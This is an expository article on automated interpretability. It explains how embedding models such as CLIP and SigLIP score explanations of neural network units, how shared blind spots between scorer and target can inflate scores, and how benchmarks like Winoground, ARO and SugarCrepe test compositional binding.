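# When the embedding model that scores an explanation shares the blind spots of the model it explains

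## How an embedding model scores an explanation

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks work inside. In one branch, researchers pick out a small component of a network, look at the inputs that make it respond, and describe those inputs in a few words. For a network that processes images, the description might be "snowmobile" or "shaggy dog". People are slow to check whether such descriptions fit, so researchers often use a second neural network, such as CLIP or SigLIP, to compute how closely the text matches an image. This is fast and inexpensive, but the second network has failings of its own. Where they coincide with the failings of the network under study, a wrong description can get a good score.

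### Units and their explanations

The target model is the network that researchers want to understand, and a unit is the part of it they want to describe. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number, called the unit's activation. The simplest example is one neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, the usual unit is a channel, which produces a small map of activations across the image. Researchers typically average the map to get one number.

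Neurons can be hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of the target model by passing them through a much wider layer, in which only a few entries are nonzero for any given input. Researchers call these entries features, and a feature is more likely than a neuron to have one recognisable meaning. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders with fewer than 60 features active at a time.

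An explanation is a short text about a unit, and the person, program or model that writes it is the explainer. Explanations for image models are often a single word or phrase, such as "nursery". Those for language models are usually longer; one feature in the collection of Paulo and colleagues has the explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". Oikarinen and colleagues describe the purpose of an explanation as approximating, in terms a human can follow, the function from input to activation. A good explanation lets a reader predict which inputs will activate the unit strongly.

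Checking one explanation by hand is easy, but the number of explanations makes checking them all impractical. The second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 channels. One set of autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used, for Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, has about 131,000 features for each of 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in all. Their human raters went through 700 passages of text to rate 81 explanations. At that rate, a single layer of 131,000 features would require more than a million passages.

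### Dual encoders

Most of the models that stand in for these human raters are dual encoders. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of them, CLIP. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a second network, the text encoder, does the same for a piece of writing. A final step in each encoder maps its output into a shared space, so the two vectors have the same number of entries and a program can compare them directly. The program computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP combines information from the image and the text only in this last calculation.

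Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions from the web. Training goes in batches. From a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives a grid of N × N numbers with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image i the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

loss(i) = −log [ e^(t·cos(i, i)) / Σⱼ e^(t·cos(i, j)) ]

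where cos(i, j) is the similarity of image i to caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and t is a scale that the model learns. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. The loss falls when the true caption outranks the N − 1 others that happen to be in the batch. Those others are mostly about something else entirely, so a model can often rank well from the words a caption contains, without registering how they combine.

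*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two encoders but replaces the softmax in this formula with a sigmoid. With the softmax, a caption's score for an image depends on the other captions in the batch. The resulting model, SigLIP, instead learns whether each text belongs to an image, without summing over the rest of the batch. This is convenient for scoring explanations because a photograph can show a dog, a sofa and a window at once, and the score for "dog" should not fall because "sofa" is also true.

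### Averaging over the strongest images

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce nearly all existing evaluations to one pattern. For each image in a set, the evaluator records the unit's activation and a number for how well the explanation applies to that image. The score is some measure of agreement between the two sets of numbers. When a model rather than a person supplies the second set, that model is the scorer, and every mistake it makes about the images affects the score.

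The most direct way to get a score is to take only the images that activate the unit most strongly, compute the similarity of each to the explanation, and average. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, built their system FALCON on a version of this. FALCON crops each strongly activating image to the region that contributes most to the activation. It then uses CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. The nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases in those captions become candidate explanations, and each candidate w gets a Word Score:

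Word Score(w) = (1/K) Σ max cos(caption, crop)

The sum runs over the K crops. Each crop contributes the highest similarity among those of its five captions that contain w, or zero if none do. The similarity is therefore computed for whole captions, not for the word alone. A word can score low because the captions containing it match poorly, or because they appear for only a few of the crops.

Kalibhat and colleagues show the scores for a unit that activates on komondors, dogs with a long white corded coat. The general words "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30) scored highest, above "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). This should be expected from any measure that ignores the images that don't activate the unit, as an example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows. Suppose a neuron activates on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal"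 both describe every image that activates the neuron, so both are perfect on those images alone. FALCON therefore looks for images that resemble the activating ones in the target model's other units but don't activate this unit, and removes any word that describes them too. For the komondor unit, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

Kalibhat and colleagues also asked people which of FALCON's words were relevant. Words that every rater accepted had an average CLIP score of 0.284, compared with 0.067 for words that every rater rejected. This is decent evidence that CLIP similarity carries information about relevance. But people rated only words that CLIP had retrieved, so their ratings can't identify good explanations that CLIP scored too low to retrieve.

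### When CLIP also writes the explanation

In FALCON the same model supplies the candidate words and the numbers that rank them. An earlier method did this in a purer form. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, start with a list of possible concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and a set of images without any labels. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP embeds all the images and all the words, and a program fills a matrix with the similarity of every image to every word.
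2. The target model processes the same images, and the program records each unit's activation on each of them.
3. For each unit, the program picks the word whose column in the matrix best matches the unit's activations.

The match between the two columns can be measured in several ways. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, and Oikarinen and Weng suggest this is probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. They settled on a measure that uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. It converts CLIP's similarities into probabilities over the word list, calculates how probable the word is for those images, and subtracts a term for how probable it is for the top images of the other units in the layer. The subtraction lowers the score of a word like "photo", which suits any image.

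CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in just under four minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with about 55 minutes for MILAN, an earlier system that trains a captioning model on human descriptions. Researchers still often compare other methods with CLIP-Dissect. For example, *LINE* (2026), which labels units with the help of a language model, shows CLIP-Dissect's labels beside its own.

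One result shows how much such a label depends on CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng ran the method on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct labels are the class names, using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds. The method still named the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. The images that most strongly activated the little blue heron unit showed things like dolphins and dinosaurs, so its label can only have been right because the classifier and CLIP rated the same images as most heron-like, though none showed a heron. The agreement helped here, but Oikarinen and Weng note that the method works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well.

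### Simulation scoring

The images that activate a unit most strongly account for only a small part of its effect on the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the output changed on each image. The top 0.2 per cent of images, about the hundred that CLIP-Dissect considers, accounted for 1.5 per cent of a channel's total effect on average. They concluded that a score should cover the whole range of activations, and adapted a test from language models in which a simulator uses the explanation to predict the activation on new inputs. The score measures how closely these predictions match the actual activations. Their simulator, which served as the scorer, was a large SigLIP model.

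Raw similarities will not do as predictions, because their scale means little to a human. Oikarinen and Weng convert them into an estimate of the probability that concept c is present in image x:

P(c | x) = σ(a·cos(c, x) + a·b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constants a and b set how steeply the probability rises and where it passes one half. Oikarinen and Weng chose the values of a and b that made the probabilities agree best with the labels of the ImageNet validation images. They had extended those labels with broader categories, so that a photograph of a beagle is also labeled as a dog and a mammal. The constants stay the same for every unit and every explanation.

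An explanation may consist of several concepts with weights, in which case the predicted activation is the weighted sum

s(x) = w₁·P(c₁ | x) + w₂·P(c₂ | x) + …

and a one-phrase explanation is simply the case of one concept with weight 1. The final score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s(x) and the real activations g(x) over N test images:

ρ = (1/N) Σ ŝ(x)·ĝ(x)

The hats mean that both columns have been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

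An invented example with five images shows the arithmetic. The explanation is "lighthouse". Calibration gave a = 40 and b = −0.15, so a similarity of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of one half. The last two columns are for a rival explanation, "tower".

| Image | Activation | Similarity to "lighthouse" | P(lighthouse) | Similarity to "tower" | P(tower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse by day | 4 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
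| Lighthouse at dusk | 5 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Church tower | 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The mean activation is 2, so the activations differ from their mean by 2, 3, −1, −2 and −2. The "lighthouse" probabilities have mean 0.458 and differ from it by 0.422, 0.312, 0.042, −0.338 and −0.438. Multiplying each activation difference by the matching probability difference and adding the products gives 0.844 + 0.936 − 0.042 + 0.676 + 0.876 = 3.29. The squared differences add up to 22 for the activations and 0.583 for the probabilities, so the correlation is 3.29 / √(22 × 0.583), or 0.92. The same steps for "tower" give 0.70, so "lighthouse" gets the higher score.

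Now suppose the scorer does not distinguish church towers from lighthouses and also gives the third image a similarity of 0.20 to "lighthouse". The unit and the explanation "lighthouse" have not changed, but the explanation's score drops to 0.73, barely above its rival's.

Real scores are much lower than these. For the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.38 for the best method that Oikarinen and Weng tried, in which a smaller SigLIP model helps to choose a weighted list of concepts. Every method scored lower when a CLIP model replaced SigLIP as the simulator. They suggest that scores may be low because the neurons have no simple description, the explanations are poor, or the simulator is poor. They suspect the neurons are a large part of the reason, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A variant of their method that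 draws on dataset labels sometimes uses the term "leporid", meaning a member of the rabbit and hare family. They think the simulator has trouble interpreting this term from the name alone, so an explanation that uses it could be correct and still score low.

### Explanations as search queries

For language models, Paulo and colleagues proposed embedding scoring, a test that takes less compute. They treat the explanation as a search query and passages of text as the documents. If the explanation is good, the search should rank passages that activate the unit above those that do not. Both the query and the documents are text, so a single text encoder embeds them. The one they used was fairly small, with 400 million parameters. The query opens with an instruction to retrieve sentences related to the explanation, and passages are ranked by their cosine similarity to the query.

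The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a way of plotting it, but the quantity has a plain meaning. Pair every activating passage with every non-activating one and count how often the activating passage is closer to the query, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · ties) / (all pairs)

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one unrelated to the unit scores about 0.5. In one experiment, with 100 passages of each kind per feature, the median score was 0.67, against 0.51 for explanations assigned at random.

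The same method works for image models if a dual encoder embeds the explanation and the images. In the lighthouse example, three images activate the unit and two do not, which makes six pairs. "Lighthouse" and "tower" both order all six correctly, so each scores 1. The AUROC depends only on whether a unit is active, not how strongly, so it does not reflect a difference that the correlation showed. Paulo and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification for sparse-autoencoder features, which are zero almost everywhere.

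Paulo and colleagues estimate that embedding scoring costs about $50 per 100,000 features. Fuzzing, in which a language model reads passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation, costs $676 with Llama 70B, and simulation with the same model costs at least $3,600. But embedding scores agreed less with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32 against 0.69 for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend them for quick iteration and for roughly sorting good explanations from bad. In one failure they describe, a feature activated on the word "plus", and its explanation accurately but wordily described logical operators and conjunctions. The explanation scored 0.73 under simulation but 0.43, worse than chance, under embedding scoring, because the embeddings of sentences about installation costs, potato bread and comic-book interviews were not close to the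 explanation's, although each sentence contained the word.

### Why the image vectors are worth keeping

Dual encoders are appealing as scorers largely because they process image and text separately until the last step. An image's vector does not depend on the explanation, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every unit and every explanation. Scoring one explanation for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels on 10,000 images involves about 20 million image-text pairs. A model that processes image and text together would have to run once for each pair. A dual encoder runs 10,000 times on images and 2,048 times on short phrases, and the scores then come from multiplying the vectors. This let Oikarinen and Weng test every explanation on 10,000 images, whereas the earlier work on language models, with GPT-4 as the simulator, had used five to ten excerpts.

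The stored vector is also the only information the scorer keeps about the picture. If the image encoder gives nearly the same vector to two photographs that a person could immediately tell apart, the scorer will predict nearly the same activation for both, for any explanation.

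## What a shared blind spot is, and who shares it with whom

A blind spot is a kind of difference between inputs that matters to a human reader but that a model's output does not reflect. What counts as one depends on the reader. If an image encoder gives photographs of two different warblers nearly the same vector, that is a blind spot for a birdwatcher who needs to tell them apart, but not for most people, who would call both "small bird". What counts also depends on the output, which is a vector for a dual encoder and the activation of the unit under study for a target model. One unit may respond equally to two things that other units in the same network separate.

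*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looks for blind spots in CLIP by collecting pairs of images whose CLIP vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without text, have a similarity below 0.6. The low DINOv2 similarity is evidence that the images look very different, and if they do, CLIP has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar method, with limits of 0.9 and 0.55, to find images that may cause errors in chatbots that rely on CLIP's image encoder.

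The recipe misses a pair of images when neither CLIP nor DINOv2 encodes the difference between them, because both similarities are then high. A shared blind spot is one that two models have in common, so neither can be used to detect the other's mistake. The same thing can happen when one model scores an explanation of another.

### Who the scorer can agree with

A scorer can share blind spots with the explainer, the target model, or the person who will read the explanation, but only sharing them with the reader is desirable.

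The simulator shares a blind spot with the explainer when both models attach the same wrong meaning to a phrase. Oikarinen and Weng say that the two should be different models for this reason. Otherwise, they write, an explainer could use a private code or a misunderstood concept and "still receive a high score if the simulator shares this misunderstanding". A private code is easier to catch because a person reading it will notice that it makes no sense. A misunderstood concept is an ordinary word, such as "apple", that both models apply to more or fewer images than people would, so the explanation looks fine to a reader and gets a high score.

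Two separate models can share the same misunderstandings. Oikarinen and Weng used two SigLIP models, ViT-L-16-384 to write explanations and SO400M-14-384 as the simulator that scores them. They think the explainer's treatment of concepts is probably closer to the simulator's than dataset labels are. They also ask that a simulator be "human aligned", meaning that it predicts the activations a person would predict. A simulator that fully met this condition would not share an explainer's misunderstandings, so the rule about separate models would be unnecessary. But their calibration can't achieve this, because two images that are equally similar to "apple" still get the same probability.

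The rule about separate models also doesn't cover the target. Even if a careful person writes the explanation, so that the explainer and the scorer have nothing in common, the scorer and the unit may both treat two kinds of image alike. The predictions will then match the activations for a reason that the explanation doesn't mention.

### The fruit and the word

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 show an apple, 100 show only the written word "apple", and 800 show neither. The unit has an activation of 1 on the 200 images with the fruit or the word, and 0 on the rest. The scorer gives "apple" a probability of 1 on the same 200 images and 0 on the rest, so the correlation between the activations and the probabilities is 1.0.

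A person who takes "apple" to mean the fruit would predict an activation on only 100 images. For columns of zeros and ones, the Pearson correlation simplifies to

ρ = (b − u·h) / √[u(1 − u)·h(1 − h)]

where u is the share of images that activate the unit, h is the share on which the person predicts an activation, and b is the share where both are true. Here u = 0.2, h = 0.1 and b = 0.1, which gives

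ρ = (0.1 − 0.02) / √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.08 / 0.12 ≈ 0.67

The true explanation is "the fruit or the word 'apple'". The person using it predicts every activation correctly, giving a correlation of 1.0. The scorer also reaches 1.0, assuming it applies the longer phrase to the same 200 images. So the person's predictions favour the true explanation by 0.33, while the scorer gives both explanations the same score.

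The table adds a unit that activates on the fruit alone.

| Unit activates on | Predictions from | Score of "apple" | Score of "the fruit or the word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and word | Person | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fruit and word | Scorer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fruit only | Person | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fruit only | Scorer | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The scorer can't rank the two explanations for either unit, so this failure comes from its own blind spot and doesn't depend on the target. The target does affect whether the tied scores are high or low. For the fruit-only unit, the correct explanation scores only 0.67, which gives a researcher some reason to look at the images. For the unit that also activates on the word, the wrong explanation gets a perfect score, so the researcher has no such reason.

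"Apple" scores highly even if the scorer's confusion is only partial. If the scorer gives the 100 images of the word a probability of 0.5, the correlation is still 0.94. The AUROC stays at 1.0 because those images rank above the 800 unrelated ones. The person's predictions give an AUROC of 0.75.

### The argument and its premises

The case against trusting such scores has three premises and a conclusion:

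1. The score measures how well the unit's activations agree with the scorer's application of the explanation.
2. The scorer has blind spots.
3. The target model or the explainer shares some of them.
4. Therefore a high score is least informative where the blind spots coincide.

Premise 1 follows from how researchers calculate the scores, but a score can depend less on the explanation than it seems to. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines tests in which a language model, the simulator, predicts another model's output with the help of an explanation. The simulator often made its predictions mainly by solving the task itself, and the explanation changed them only a little. Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut, but then an explanation can score well just by revealing which class each hidden label stands for. One baseline did this and beat the other concept-based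 explanations, although it contained no information about the model being explained.

A dual encoder can't ignore the explanation in this way, because it needs a text to compute a similarity. But the similarity may hardly depend on whether the text fits. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a blank white image to a vision-language model, which combines an image encoder with a language model. They add the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature to the encoder's activations and ask the model to describe the image. One of their measures is a CLIP score, the average similarity between the description and the five images that activate the feature most, masked to show only the active regions. These descriptions scored 0.186, while descriptions produced by adding a random direction instead scored 0.179.

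Another of their measures did show a difference. They used an image generator to make pictures from each description, then checked whether the pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did. The AUROC was 0.69 for the real directions and 0.44 for the random ones. The CLIP score covers only strongly activating images, which favours vague phrases, such as "white" and "dog" in FALCON. Premise 1 is more likely to hold when the score is a correlation over a whole test set.

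Premise 2 is hard to dispute. The search for CLIP-blind pairs is designed to find cases of it, and CLIP-type models are also weak at binding attributes to objects and can treat a written word as the thing it names. It is unclear how many explanations this affects. A scorer that can't tell a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere may still recognise snowmobiles well.

Premise 3 is the least certain. Two models can both have blind spots without having the same ones, so the question is whether their errors are correlated, meaning that they fail together more often than chance would predict. Models with parts or training in common are more likely to share a blind spot, and we can check any method for this overlap.

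The conclusion follows if "informative" means able to separate a right explanation from a wrong one. But it applies only to explanations whose differences all fall within the blind spot. In the apple example, the scorer would still correctly reject "pear".

### What published methods have in common

The overlap can be complete, because a model can score explanations of itself. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, describe parts of images with phrases such as "a long snout". A language model supplies the phrases, 4,229 for ImageNet. CLIP's image encoder processes the image with the part circled in red or everything else blurred, and CLIP's text encoder turns the phrases into vectors. The CLIP model being explained therefore also chooses the phrases and computes how well they fit. This suits the paper's purpose,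 which is to find out what the two encoders have learned in common, but it can't show whether a person would accept the phrases.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a language model as the scorer, but the explanation and its score still depend on the same captioner. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, captions each square. Google's language model Gemma writes an explanation from the captions and activations of five images, then uses it to predict activations from the captions of ten others. Anything LLaVA leaves out of its captions is missing from both steps. LLaVA also relies on CLIP's image encoder, so a blind spot in CLIP can affect both the explanation and the score even though the scoring formula doesn't include CLIP. Chiaburu and colleagues note that Gemma's explanations consist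 mostly of rather generic terms, and that captioning may discard visual information.

The overlap is different in Ferrando and colleagues' work. They explain two image encoders, the version of SigLIP inside Gemma 3 and the encoder inside InternVL3-14B, and the complete vision-language models write the explanations. The scores come from OpenAI's CLIP, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the segmentation model SAM 2, which marks the region of an image that fits the explanation. For Gemma 3, the CLIP score still pairs one dual encoder with the image encoder from another. The generated pictures avoid this pairing, but they would not solve the apple problem. Pictures generated from the description "apple" would probably show fruit and activate the unit, and the test would never produce the written word.

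In *LINE*, the labeling method and one of its two evaluations share an image generator, SDXL. The language model Llama 3.1 8B proposes labels, SDXL draws pictures of them, and the method keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit most. The CoSy benchmark also tests labels on SDXL pictures. The other evaluation correlates activations with SigLIP similarities and uses no generated images. *LINE* includes it partly to address the suspicion that the method exploits the benchmark.

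A blind spot can also affect a score that involves no explanation at all. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a version of CLIP whose vectors have 55,296 entries, fewer than 1 per cent of them active for a typical input. They name each entry, or feature, after the words that activate it most through the model's own text encoder. To measure how interpretable the features are, they use a quantity called Clarity. For a feature that activates on n images, it is

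Clarity = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(e(xⱼ), e(xₖ))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images and e is the image encoder of OpenAI's original CLIP. They then average over features. On ImageNet, their sparser model reached 0.559, compared with 0.521 for the better of two sparse autoencoders made for existing CLIP models.

Clarity is high when OpenAI's encoder gives a feature's images similar vectors. Suppose two images of apples have a similarity of 0.8, and so do two images of the word. If a fruit and a word also have a similarity of 0.8, the unit from the apple example gets a Clarity of 0.8 and appears to stand for one thing. If their similarity is 0.4, Clarity falls to 0.60. Qin and colleagues report a similar case, in which the strongest images for their "dog" and "cat" features include photographs, logos and written text. They take this as a sign of robust visual understanding,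 which may be right, but Clarity doesn't show whether a feature responds to animals or to writing. The overlap between the scoring model and the model it explains probably isn't why Sparse CLIP did better than its rivals, since those autoencoders were also applied to CLIP models.

Chiaburu and colleagues give another reason not to treat such a figure as a measure of explanation quality. They compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset, and found no correlation between the Monosemanticity Score, another measure based on similarity, and how well Gemma's explanations predicted activations.

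| Method | Target | Explainer | Scorer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng | Classifiers such as ResNet-50 | SigLIP ViT-L-16-384 | SigLIP SO400M-14-384 | Model family of explainer and scorer |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | CLIP | The same CLIP, with phrases from a language model | The same CLIP | All but the list of phrases |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP | Gemma, with LLaVA 1.5 captions | The same Gemma, with LLaVA 1.5 captions | Language model and captioner |
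| Ferrando and colleagues | Image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B | Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B | CLIP, SAM 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Target is part of explainer; CLIP and Gemma 3's encoder are of one type |
| *LINE* | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, DINOv3 | Llama 3.1 8B with SDXL | CoSy with SDXL; SigLIP | Image generator, in CoSy only |
| Qin and colleagues | Sparse CLIP | Its own text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP image encoder | Target and explainer trained together; scorer of the same type |

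Some researchers try to subtract the scorer's own tendencies. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested whether a ResNet-50 that classified coloured digits relied on colour or on shape. They moved some of the ResNet's channels into CLIP's image encoder and compared the similarities to four captions before and after the change, so that any preference CLIP already had would cancel out. This can remove a constant bias, such as one towards colour captions, but it can't restore a difference that CLIP's vectors don't contain, because the similarities would be equal both before and after.

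### Whom the explanation is for

A defender of shared scorers can accept this arithmetic and still say that the score of 1.0 was right. An explanation is supposed to let someone predict the unit's activations, and the scorer predicted all 1,000 from the word "apple". If the target treats the fruit and the word as one thing, the unit represents that combined concept, and a scorer with the same concept is better suited to judging the explanation. The person's 0.67 only shows that people group things differently from the network. On this view, a scorer that agrees with people would make worse predictions and penalise units for representing concepts that aren't human.

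There is some evidence that models explain a target better when they are similar to it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and found that Llama-3.1-8B and its variants did this best. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved when it first learned to map the features into its own activations. These results are about explainers, so using them to argue for a shared scorer assumes that similarity also helps with scoring. The paper also relied on models to evaluate the descriptions. A language model compared each description with a reference label, and a simulator predicted activations from it. Some of the new descriptions scored higher than the reference labels on the simulator's measure, which may mean that they are better descriptions or only that they suit the simulator better.

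Whether the defence works depends on who will use the explanation. If the user is a program that applies words exactly as the scorer does, 1.0 is the right score. For example, a company might store the label "apple" and later use the same dual encoder to pick out images likely to activate the unit, and the encoder would find all 200.

People write explanations in words mostly for other people to use. Someone who reads the explanation "apple" will wrongly predict that a handwritten shopping list with the word "apple" on it won't activate the unit. "The fruit or the word 'apple'" describes the network's own concept accurately, and a person can predict every activation from it, so the network doesn't need to have a human concept. A scorer that shares the target's blind spot scores this longer explanation no higher than "apple".

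An automatic search for explanations may never add the extra words. Oikarinen and Weng's method builds an explanation one concept at a time and adds another only if it raises the correlation by more than 0.02. If the explainer treats the fruit and the word alike, "apple" already has a correlation of 1.0 with the unit, so the search stops there.

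## Tests of whether these models know which word goes with which thing

"A red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle" contain the same words and differ only in binding, that is, in which colour belongs to which object. A scorer with bag-of-words behaviour responds to the words in an explanation but ignores their arrangement, so it gives both phrases the same similarity to any picture. Since 2022, researchers have built a series of tests for this weakness. Dual encoders do badly on the strictest tests, though how badly depends partly on what counts as a pass.

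### Winoground and the group score

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) matches two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. One item has pictures for "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Since the words are the same, a scorer can't pass by noticing that one caption mentions something missing from the picture. Four experts wrote 400 such items and searched the Getty Images library for matching pictures.

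Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i to caption j, where caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. Thrush and colleagues defined three measures:

- An item passes the text score if each image is closer to its own caption: s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁.
- It passes the image score if each caption is closer to its own image: s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂.
- It passes the group score if all four inequalities hold.

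The four inequalities together mean that both correct pairings outscore both wrong ones. If a scorer draws the four similarities independently from the same distribution, all 4! = 24 rankings are equally likely. The correct pairings take the top two places in 2! × 2! = 4 of them, so the scorer passes with probability 4/24 = 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. The text score and the image score each have a chance level of 1/4. Multiplying these would give 1/16, which is too low because both scores use the same four similarities, and a high s₁₁ helps with both.

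Thrush and colleagues tried twelve types of model, and none did much better than chance. Only one version of one model passed the lightbulb item, by a margin of 0.00013. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) reports a group score of 7.5 per cent from a later run of ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. To score people, Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image and one caption at a time and used the share who saw a match as the similarity. People scored 85.5 per cent, according to *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

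A model can fail some items without having any trouble with binding, however. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", goes with a picture of a zebra. Diwan, Berry and colleagues argued in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) that many items also require common sense or the recognition of small details. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that 19.5 per cent of items need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent contain unusual text. The two pictures in an item also come from separate searches, so they usually differ in setting, layout and style as well as in what the captions describe.

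### ARO and the swapped caption

Four hundred items covering many kinds of language are too few to show which relations a model gets wrong. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) therefore generated a much larger test, ARO (attribution, relation and order). They used Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images labeled with their objects and the objects' properties and relations. A program cropped an image to the smallest box that held two of the objects, wrote a true caption from a template, and made a false one by swapping two parts of the caption.

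The test has 23,937 items on relations, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse", and 28,748 on properties, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Each item has one image and two captions, so guessing gives 50 per cent. CLIP reached 62 per cent on properties. Its score on relations is 59 per cent in the paper's detailed table but 63 per cent in the text. BLIP, a model from Salesforce, reached 88 per cent on properties but only 59 per cent on relations.

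The relation figures are rough because they give each relation equal weight, even though some relations have only about ten items. Nearly two thirds of the items are about left and right, where every model scored between 49 and 52 per cent.

Two further tasks test word order in general. Each takes captions from an existing collection, COCO or Flickr30k, and adds four scrambled versions of each caption, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. "Remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" might become "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". CLIP chose the original caption 46 per cent of the time on COCO and 59 per cent on Flickr30k. Both are well above chance, but a person would almost always choose correctly.

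Yuksekgonul and colleagues also showed why ordinary tests had not exposed the problem. In image-text retrieval, a standard test, a model has to find the right caption for an image among thousands. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50 per cent of COCO images. When the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption, CLIP still did so for 34 per cent, and BLIP fell only from 81 to 69 per cent. As in CLIP's training batches, few of the competing captions contain the same words, so a model can often find the right one without using word order. A good retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge an explanation whose meaning depends on word order.

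### SugarCrepe and the models that saw no image

"The grass is eating the horse" is false of almost any picture, so a reader can reject it without looking. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could choose the right caption without seeing the picture. It used two text-only models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each chose the caption it scored higher. On 9 of 10 tasks from ARO and two similar collections, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

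This matters more for interpreting high ARO scores than low ones. CLIP's 62 per cent on properties is still a failure, and a worse one if the items were easier than they looked. But BLIP could have reached its 88 per cent partly by ruling out implausible phrases such as "open cat".

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote true COCO captions into false ones, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
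2. People checked each new caption against the image and removed any that happened to be true.
3. A program measured how much each text-only model favoured the true caption over the false one, and deleted items until each model favoured the false caption as often as the true one.

After the last step, a model can no longer pick the right caption by plausibility or grammar. The resulting test has 7,512 items, each with one image and two captions, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that CLIP models still lack compositional understanding, and that earlier papers had greatly overestimated how much special training improved it.

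SugarCrepe covers seven types of error, but only two of them, swapped objects and swapped properties, keep the same words in both captions. These make up 912 items, or 12 per cent. In the other 6,600, the false caption replaces a word or adds something that isn't in the picture. A perfect bag-of-words scorer would get all of those right and half of the swaps by chance, scoring 94 per cent overall. The 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona ran on SugarCrepe scored between 78 and 85 per cent overall, which a model could reach without binding.

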